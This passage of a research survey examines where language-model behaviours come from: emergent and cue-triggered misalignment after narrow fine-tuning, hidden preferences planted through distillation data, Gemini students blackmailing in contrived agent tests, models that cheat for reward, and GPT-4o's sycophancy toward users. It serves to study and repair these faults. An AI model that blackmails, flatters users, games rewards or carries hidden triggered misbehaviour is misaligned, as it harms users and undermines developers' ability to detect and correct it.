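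Drake and Eberstadt also found that a smaller adapter can cause more misalignment. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with a rank-1 adapter, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Training all the weights on the same data gave a rate of only 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that the model already has. However, each adapter figure comes from one training run, and the 7- and 14-billion-weight models didn't show the pattern. Bad medical advice led to a misalignment rate of about 22% in the 32-billion-weight model even when all its weights were trainable.

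Some of the misalignment also depends on particular attention heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) selected five heads in each misaligned model and restored their base-model contributions. This reduced misalignment more than doing the same with randomly chosen heads.

### Retraining on harmless examples

The simplest repair requires no diagnosis. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and continued training it on secure code. After 35 steps, which used fewer than 200 examples, the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

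After longer training, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Harmless data from another subject was therefore better at stopping misbehaviour from spreading beyond code than at correcting the insecure coding itself. Some kinds of misbehaviour also remained slightly above their original level after 180 steps.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of harmless data matters. They made 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They misaligned a model on each one, then retrained it on good examples from each of the 12. Most combinations brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects, whichever task had caused the fault.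 This is good evidence that the repair generalises, since the prompts covered many subjects that were not in the retraining data. But the test did not include prompts built to imitate the data that had caused the fault.

Stopping training early may avoid the need for a repair. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code. Stopping at step 8 kept them aligned and didn't reduce their performance on the coding task.

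### Removed, or confined to certain contexts?

A model can pass the usual eight questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

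To test retraining directly, they then trained GPT-4o on insecure code, followed by 10,000 harmless conversations. They asked it the eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table compares the result with three cases without this retraining.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
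| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, bad medical advice that always came with a formatting instruction | 0.0% | 22.8% |

The first three rows come from Dubiński and colleagues, who took the first from the original study. Retraining left some misalignment in coding contexts, where GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. But the remaining rate of 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, from eight questions with 100 answers each across three training runs. Mixing the harmless data with the bad data left far more misalignment hidden, although harmless examples outnumbered bad ones by a wider margin in the mixture. A likely reason is that bad examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the behaviour until training ends.

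*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026), in the last row, shows that harmless data are not needed to confine the fault. Every training example was harmful and included an instruction to put the answer between special tags. After this training, the model behaved well whenever the instruction was missing. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. Confinement was weaker for financial advice, where the same model misbehaved in 16% of answers without the instruction and 40% with it.

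Retraining was less successful on a fault that came from reinforcement learning, and worked mainly in contexts like those in the retraining data. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks to earn reward and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-style prompts brought misalignment to zero in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks as agents.

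Whether the repair lasts is also uncertain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round could misalign the model. They conclude that the apparent speed of the repair depended heavily on the difference in length.

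On balance, when emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, retraining on harmless data removes most of it. The misalignment that remains appears mostly in contexts that resemble the bad data. Examining the model's internal features may help detect emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests at that level.

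The cues that trigger misbehavior can be hard to guess. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil, a form of inoculation prompting, the model later misbehaved when told to be direct and honest. Developers who know which data were bad can at least write test prompts in the same style, and could use the top-ranked examples from an attribution method as templates. If they still have the original weights, they can also discard the faulty adapter and train a new one without the bad data, which avoids a search for remaining misbehavior in the old one.

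## Traits of OLMo 3 and Gemini that survive data filtering

In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers know where the bad data is, and it usually covers one subject. A chatbot's everyday habits rarely have such an obvious source. Two informal research posts from 2026 describe tests of whether filtering can remove these habits. Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, studied OLMo 3, and Engels and Nanda studied Gemini in a June post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In both models, deleting the SFT examples that seemed most responsible for a trait usually left the trait in place.

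### Seven habits of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee needed to retrain many times, so they built a substitute for OLMo 3's SFT stage that takes much less compute. They trained a rank-64 adapter on the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model, using about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the SFT data with the same mix of categories. The resulting model is a much weaker assistant than the official one. An LLM judge rated 49% of its answers as usable replies, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the official one.

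They then chose seven behaviours that seemed more common after SFT:

- using bold type and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- giving politically liberal answers;
- giving answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party;
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing potentially harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere.

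Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, scored each adapter's answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

To decide what to delete, Rosser and Lee ranked all 25,000 training examples for each behaviour in four ways. One ranking used influence estimates from EK-FAC. Another used an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored every example from $-5$ to 5. A third used a probe. A larger OLMo model wrote responses that strongly showed the behaviour and others that showed the opposite, and a logistic regression found the direction in activation space that best separated them. Examples whose activations lay furthest along that direction ranked highest.

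The fourth ranking adapted an idea from Goodfire's work on OLMo 2. Goodfire's probe compared two responses inside one model, whereas Rosser and Lee compared one text inside two models. If $h_0(x)$ and $h_1(x)$ are the average activations for text $x$ before and after SFT, and $q_1, \dots, q_K$ are questions that bring out the behaviour, then

$$v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[h_1(q_k) - h_0(q_k)\right], \qquad \text{score}(x) = \frac{v \cdot \left[h_1(x) - h_0(x)\right]}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

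A training example scores highly if SFT changed the model's activations on it in the same direction as on those questions.

### Removing up to a quarter of the data

For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of the examples, trained a new adapter on the rest, and compared it with one trained after removing the same number at random. Removing the examples ranked highest for refusal made refusal less common. For the other six behaviours, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal.

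The apparent exception, the probe for ethical frameworks, probably arose because the training failed to turn the model into an assistant at all. The adapter trained after that removal scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour too. In a further test, the researchers removed increasing amounts of the data, chosen either by the LLM judge's ranking for both-sides answers or at random. The behaviour declined at about the same rate in both cases, so the amount of training data mattered more than which examples it contained.

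The phrase "your feelings are valid" was especially hard to remove. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing 2,500 examples did not change how often the model used the phrase. A ranking can miss some of the 50, so the model may still have trained on a few of them, but a habit that depended on those examples should have weakened.

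Bold type could be tested more directly, because a pair of asterisks marks it in the training text. Rosser and Lee deleted all these marks, changed nothing else in the examples, and retrained. The share of answers with bold type did not fall. This is stronger evidence than deleting whole examples would give, because the model trains on answers without bold type. The model must have learned to use bold type before SFT, although the test covers only one small adapter.

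### The same methods on risky financial advice

Bad rankings would produce the same failure. To test for this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 for removal, then retrained the model and asked it the usual eight questions 100 times each.

| Basis for removing 6,000 examples | Risky advice among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
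|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The LLM judge and the probe clearly work when the bad data is distinct. EK-FAC's advantage over random removal is small enough to be due to chance, since each figure is based on only 800 answers. EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but left about twice as much misalignment. Paulo and colleagues found that bad examples can differ in their effects, so the ones EK-FAC missed may have been unusually harmful. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

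This is an easier problem than the one in OLMo 3's real data, because half of the examples were bad, the bad ones were all about one subject, and the other half did not teach misalignment. The judge's instructions may also have suited some behaviours better than others. Rosser and Lee told it to ignore each example's topic and look for signs such as deference to the user, hedging and uncritical reasoning. These signs are obviously related to both-sides answers but hardly to bold type, so the judge's failure on bold type is weaker evidence than its failure on both-sides answers.

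### Most of the habits return after training on code

Rosser and Lee next trained adapters on the coding problems alone, and on the reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours appeared again, but bold type and remarks about valid feelings were less common than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

A model trained on the coding problems plus the quarter of examples ranked highest for refusal refused more often than one trained on the full sample without its top 10%. This is good evidence that SFT teaches refusal through a recognisable group of examples, since the model refuses more when they are present. It also fits the result from OLMo 2, where filtering reduced harmful compliance, which is a failure to refuse.

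Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the other habits. SFT might teach them through faint signals in nearly all the data, including the code. Alternatively, the mid-trained model might already be able to imitate an assistant with these habits, so that any training on assistant-like answers brings out the whole persona. They favour the second explanation for OLMo 3, since its mid-training data already included instructions and worked reasoning. Some of this material came from Tulu 3, which Ai2 also reused for SFT.

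To test whether the mid-trained model already had these habits, the researchers made it begin its reasoning with "Okay,", as it often does anyway. This brought its measured behaviour closer to the SFT model's, as did counting only its usable answers. The gap disappeared for some behaviours but remained for bold type, valid feelings and refusal. They also cut off the official SFT model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. The mid-trained model usually showed the behaviour too, except for valid feelings and refusal.

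These tests suggest that the model learned to validate feelings during SFT, but filtering did not remove the habit. The persona explanation is therefore incomplete. Training on related material, such as sympathetic answers that never use the word "valid", might be enough to produce the phrase. The researchers did not test this.

They also repeated some of the experiments with an OLMo 3 model that had been pretrained but not mid-trained. It needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for valid feelings when they removed 10% of the data. Training on a narrow subject also brought back less of the assistant's behaviour than it had in the mid-trained model. Both results suggest that mid-training contributes to the persona. But models that scored lower on a behaviour often also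 scored lower as assistants, so some of filtering's apparent success may come from making the models worse overall.

Filtering can be much more effective at removing knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from pretraining data, using medical ability as a stand-in for undesirable capabilities. This greatly weakened the models' medical abilities, and removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering probably works better on knowledge because a model needs medical text to learn medicine, while it can learn to present both sides of a question from text about almost anything.

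### Gemini's doubts about the date, blackmail and distress

Developers often take the responses for SFT from another language model, called the teacher. This is a form of distillation, and the model that trains on the responses is the student. Google DeepMind studied three traits of a Gemini model that had gone through SFT but no later training:

- Date confusion. The model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test asks for summaries of documents dated 2026, with 800 prompts in all.
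- Blackmail. The model is working as an agent in a contrived scenario and has the opportunity to blackmail someone.
- Negative emotion. The tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and an LLM judge rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

The researchers compared the complete training pipelines for Gemini 3 Flash and OLMo 3 to find where the traits came from. After SFT, only Gemini had the three traits. The pipelines differ in the pretrained model, the prompts and the responses, so the researchers changed one at a time.

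Each run started from the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash and trained it on responses to the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. In one run, these were the responses OLMo had trained on, which came from two other open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In the other runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro or one of two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote new responses.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it trained on OLMo's. Since the prompts and the student were identical, the difference must have come from the responses. The results with Kimi and GLM supported this, because the student's scores tended to be higher when the teacher's were.

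Negative emotion followed a different pattern. Replacing Gemini's prompts with OLMo's reduced it, while changing the teacher made little difference. It could come from Gemini's prompts themselves, or from frustrated responses that Gemini gives only to those prompts. The pretrained model also matters, since OLMo scored significantly lower than Gemini after both had trained on OLMo's data.

A lack of ability probably explains why OLMo avoids blackmail, since it almost never recognises the opportunity in its reasoning, but it doesn't explain why the choice of training responses affected Gemini. The Gemini student trained on OLMo's responses recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and when it did, it was the least likely of them to blackmail.

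### Replacing responses and dropping prompts

To find which of the 10,000 responses carry the traits, Google DeepMind's researchers guessed at several groups of prompts that might be responsible. An LLM judge picked out 734 prompts for which a response from Gemini or OLMo mentioned a date, and 540 for which a response involved role-play. For each group, the researchers trained the student on four versions of the data. The table shows date confusion results for the date prompts and blackmail results for the role-play prompts.

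| Source of responses to the chosen prompts | Source of responses to all other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo | Trait present |
| None (prompts missing) | OLMo | Trait absent |
| OLMo | Gemini | Trait absent |
| None (prompts missing) | Gemini | Trait present |

Replacing Gemini's responses to 5% or 7% of the prompts removed the trait, while dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. Ordinary filtering also drops the most suspicious examples, but the other 93% to 95% of Gemini's responses are still enough to produce the trait.

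These groups are sufficient for the traits when OLMo's responses fill the rest of the dataset. Google DeepMind also calls them necessary, but they are not necessary in the usual sense, because the traits survive without them. The third row shows that responses from another teacher can counteract what the rest of the data teaches. A response that accepts a 2026 date without comment gives the model an example of what to do instead of doubting the date. Luo and colleagues' work on abstention showed the same contrast between rewriting and deletion.

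Replacing responses also has an advantage for diagnosis, because it keeps the subjects and size of the training set constant, while deleting a large group of examples changes both. Google DeepMind compares this to studying a model component by replacing its activations with those from another input instead of setting them to zero.

The two traits also differ in how widely their causes are spread. When the researchers mixed Gemini and OLMo responses at random, date confusion rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share. No group of prompts except the date prompts affected it more than its size would predict. Almost every group affected blackmail, which increased with fewer Gemini responses, although the results were noisier. One group contained only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the total, all from the safety dataset WildGuardMix and each refused by Gemini or OLMo. Using Gemini's responses to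 these prompts was enough to increase blackmail.

The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that the student inherits this tendency. If so, a filter that looks for blackmail or threats would miss most of the relevant examples. A developer would have to guess that the blackmail is connected to role-play before knowing which responses to replace.

### Why a trait might survive filtering

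In the experiments on Gemini, SFT on OLMo's responses removed both date confusion and blackmail. Pretraining therefore had not fixed these two traits so firmly that no SFT data could change them.

A related possible explanation is underspecification, where the SFT prompts never cover a situation and the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. The choice of prompts cannot explain the difference in date confusion or blackmail, because both traits appeared or disappeared while the prompts stayed the same. Underspecification remains a plausible explanation for negative emotion, since few of OLMo's prompts may resemble a conversation in which the user keeps rejecting the answer.

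Subliminal learning would be harder to detect in the data. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. The student can also pick up misalignment this way, and the same effect occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like a single vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's outputs.

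Two findings are evidence against subliminal learning in this case. Subliminal learning needs a teacher and student that started from the same initial weights, but date confusion and blackmail passed between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which started from different weights. The students also showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail, which would be surprising if a student simply copied its teacher's traits.

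In the simplest version of the persona explanation, the student infers from the data that it is Gemini and adopts everything it learned about Gemini during pretraining. The three traits should then appear and disappear together, but they did not. In a more flexible version, the student infers from its SFT data what kind of assistant would write such responses, and date confusion is part of that character. This would explain why date confusion survives when the examples about dates are missing, and why coding problems alone bring back most of OLMo 3's habits.

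The remaining explanation is that a filter removes the obvious examples but misses mild ones, such as a response that shows slight surprise at a date, and the student model generalises from these to the stronger form. Google DeepMind could not decide between this explanation and the flexible persona. Date confusion rises steadily with Gemini's share of the data, which is weak evidence for a persona, but many mild examples would have the same effect.

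Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher that favours gambles and sometimes invents reasons for breaking a rule against them. Students from three model families picked up the same way of reasoning, and could do so even when the training dilemmas allowed either option. No response in that data broke a rule, so a filter for violations would have removed nothing. But the students also trained on the teacher's written reasoning, which could contain milder rationalisations.

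Distilled models do not always inherit their teacher's traits. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, measured censorship in DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that scored 45 points higher for censorship on China-sensitive questions than on matched control questions. Models trained on its answers to financial problems became better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American model they started from. The work comes from CTGT, which markets AI to financial firms. The result is consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that transfer depends on the trait and on the prompts the teacher answers. The teacher's answers to a narrow set of financial questions may have contained little evidence of how it handles politics.

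### Finding and removing a planted trait

Planting a trait lets researchers check whether a method has found the right cause. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the Phantom Transfer dataset, which contains responses from a teacher with a hidden preference and from the same teacher without it. They report that GradDiff can identify the trait without being given a description of it.

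Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, describes a teacher that was instructed to like Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom and answered ordinary prompts. The dataset leaves out responses that openly mention the subject, but a student trained on the rest still acquires the preference. GradDiff's descriptions mentioned US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, which match the four subjects.

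Removing the trait was harder than identifying it, and it required knowing what the trait was. The researchers replaced 1% of the documents with matching clean ones, retrained, and measured how often the student mentioned the subject. The rate fell from 63% to 61% when they chose the documents at random, to 54% with an LLM judge, and to 37% with MAGIC, which traces influence through the training run. SwapMagic, their own variant of MAGIC, reduced it to 31%, about half the original rate.

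As with Gemini, replacing documents generally worked better than dropping them. But replacing randomly chosen documents also helped, so some of the benefit comes from the clean responses themselves. Having these responses also makes the test unusually favourable, because a developer with an ordinary SFT dataset has no matching version of each response without the unwanted trait. The researchers' first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

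## ChatGPT's goblins and GPT-4o's flattery, traced to reward signals

The studies of OLMo 3 and Gemini looked for the source of a habit in SFT examples. OpenAI traced two faults in ChatGPT to the reward signals it used in reinforcement learning. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, which grew over several models in 2025 and 2026. The other was flattery that lasted a few days in April 2025. OpenAI investigated its own product in both cases, and most of the evidence comes from its blog posts.

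### From a rise in goblins to one reward

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one answer that included the explanation "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company looked for the cause.

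In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" in responses asked for those words to be included. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% and use of "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI examined which responses contained the words. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt (an instruction the model reads before the conversation) that asked for playful language and delight in the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other.

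This is only a correlation. The prompt would probably produce some extra goblins even if training never rewarded them, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more about fantasy games. But neither explains the rise from one model to the next, unless more people were choosing Nerdy, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was making the models mention goblins more often.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some mentioning goblins or gremlins and others not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not report how many datasets there were, how large the score differences were or how other rewards compared.

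Comparing responses to the same task rules out that tasks about fantasy earn higher scores. But it doesn't show that the reward responded to the word itself, since a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. A developer could test this without any retraining by replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "problem" and rescoring the response. OpenAI has not published such a test.

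For explaining the habit, though, the correlation may be enough. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes the model's weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$(r - \bar r) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $r$ is the response's score, $\bar r$ is the average score of responses to that prompt, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after the tokens before it. The same factor, $r - \bar r$, multiplies every token. If a playful response scores 8 and the average is 6, training makes all of its words more likely, including "goblin", even if it earned the extra points for a joke in another sentence. Words that are equally common in low-scoring responses tend to cancel out over many examples. A word that appears mostly in high-scoring responses does not. OpenAI has not said exactly which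 training rule it uses, but rules of this kind generally share the property.

### How the habit could spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from responses without it. The company tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the prompt had tripled from 1% to 3%, for example, a rate of 0.01% without it would have risen to about 0.03%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other responses.

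Transfer is plausible because the model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy prompt. But it isn't inevitable, since Saxena's medical-advice model misbehaved only when its formatting instruction was present. The parallel growth could also have come from another reward, or some of the SFT data, encouraging creature metaphors everywhere. A direct test would be to train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins when the prompt is absent. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

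The company also describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit from one model to the next. The reward favours playful responses, some of which mention goblins, so the model uses the word more often in later responses. Developers then reuse some of these responses as SFT examples, which can spread the habit to contexts where the Nerdy reward never applied. Gemini similarly passed on a habit of expressing doubt about the date through responses written for another model.

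OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The data therefore contained examples that could feed a loop, but it is hard to say how much they mattered without knowing what share of the data they made up or how a model trained without them would behave. Goodfire planted goblins in training data and showed that a small share can be enough to produce the habit.

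The reward may have strengthened an existing habit instead of creating one. OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1, and Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger who searched old chats, found goblins and gremlins going back to GPT-4o, though one person's chats can't establish when the habit began. It may come from the way people write online. Ace Linguist points out that Tumblr users often call themselves goblins and that OpenAI reportedly made a deal in 2024 to train on Tumblr data. Whatever the source, the model must have learned to use the word in earlier training, because a reward can only reinforce responses that the model already writes.

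### Retiring, filtering and forbidding

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. This is good evidence that the personality was producing many of the mentions, as the traffic figures had suggested. It does not show whether the reward caused them, because users had only lost access to the prompt and the model's weights had not changed.

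For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. The fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. This increase supports OpenAI's view that the habit no longer depended on the prompt, though other differences between the two models could have contributed.

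OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction. It barred the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (Willison, 2026). The instruction appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026).

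The habit remained in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. The instruction also affects only the product that includes it. In early May, ChatGPT began to mention "the filesystem goblin" and a "file-format goblin wearing a necktie" while discussing a presentation with TidBITS's writer, who then added a ban on goblins to the account's settings.

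*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI's explanation, gives mixed evidence about how well the ban works. Its test put short questions to five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each, with and without the Codex instructions. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times without the instructions and never with them. But asked to name a creature beginning with "G", GPT-5.4 chose "goblin" three times with the instructions and never without them. The instructions contain thousands of other words, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the ban, and ten answers are too few to measure a modest change.

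GPT-5.5 never chose "goblin" in either test, but the tests used one-word replies, and the habit consisted of metaphors in longer answers. The results are therefore not evidence against a cause in training, as the author took them to be. One reader who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour reported goblins in every other turn of a conversation. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, provided better outside evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's statement that its traffic confirmed the trend across GPT models, with no instruction against creatures in place. This supports OpenAI's description of the habit, but not its explanation of the cause.

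### Later models

Goblin rates for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, and its successor, GPT-6, could show whether the changes to training worked, but OpenAI does not appear to have published either. The launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports scores on dozens of ability tests but none for verbal habits. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, thezvi's collection of reactions to GPT-5.6, includes an OpenAI employee's remark that people were not discussing "goblinbench" enough. The remark may have been a joke, and the employee gave no score. Several users praised the model's writing as more natural than before, which is at most a hint that goblins had become rarer.

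For GPT-6 the evidence is also indirect. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It suggests telling the model to avoid words such as "delve" and "genuinely", but doesn't list any creatures. If goblins were still common, OpenAI would probably have included them. But the guide suggests that verbal habits remain a problem, and that OpenAI still relies partly on instructions to control them.

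Even a measured fall would be weak evidence of the reward's effect. A new model differs from the last one in many ways, and OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data in the same generation of training. To separate the effects of these two changes, OpenAI would need to train models with only one of them. Filtering alone might have done little, as with most of the OLMo 3 habits that Rosser and Lee studied.

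### GPT-4o's flattery

The earlier incident was more serious and much shorter. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward could favour flattery. OpenAI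 believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A weighted sum shows how changes that look harmless alone could do this. If the total reward is

$$R(x, y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x, y)$$

then training favours whichever answer has the higher total, and adding a signal or changing a weight $w_k$ can reverse the order. Suppose a frank answer leads a flattering one by 0.7 points, and each of three changes reduces the lead by 0.3. After any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.4. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Undoing any one of them would put the frank answer ahead again, so a test that removed one change at a time would find each of them necessary for the fault, although none was sufficient.

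The numbers are invented, but the problem could arise under OpenAI's usual procedure of testing many adjustments independently and then combining them. OpenAI has not published the results of removing any single change. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have played a part. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

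OpenAI also had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users went well. But such trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn those ratings would tend to do well whether or not its answers were good for users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

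The fault was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

The rollback replaced the faulty weights, which an instruction would not have done, so it gives some coarse evidence of the cause. The previous version lacked the update and was less sycophantic, so something in the update was responsible. But the rollback undid every change at once, so the comparison cannot show that the thumbs reward was the cause. The rollback also did not remove sycophancy altogether, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

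A rollback would have been much less practical for the goblins, which had increased gradually over several releases. Returning to a version from before the rise would have meant giving up months of improvements to remove a mostly harmless metaphor.

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can count mentions of goblins in the answers of any model still available, as Arena did, but they can't inspect the rewards, the responses written during training or the SFT data. They also don't have the checkpoints needed to repeat the training without a suspected cause, so only OpenAI can run that experiment on ChatGPT. Xiao and Aranguri could run it on OLMo 2.

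The published figures are also hard to interpret. A 175% rise means the word became 2.75 times as common, but that could be a change from 4 mentions per million responses to 11, or from 4 per thousand to 11. OpenAI's written account doesn't give the starting rate, or the shares of the later increase that came from the reward and from the SFT data.

OpenAI could find the goblin habit by searching for a word. Bogdanovici argues in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that rewards for personality could also teach habits not marked by any particular word, such as a preference for certain kinds of argument or a reluctance to be negative. GPT-4o's flattery was a fault of this kind, and OpenAI's automated tests missed it.

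## Grammar, reversed facts, letter counts and birthdays: data or design?

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery and mentions of goblins to what the company had rewarded in training. A mistake can also come from a model's design, which includes the network's architecture, the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces, and the training objective, which sets what the model learns to predict. Better training examples may do little to fix such a mistake, so a developer needs to know whether to change the data or the design.

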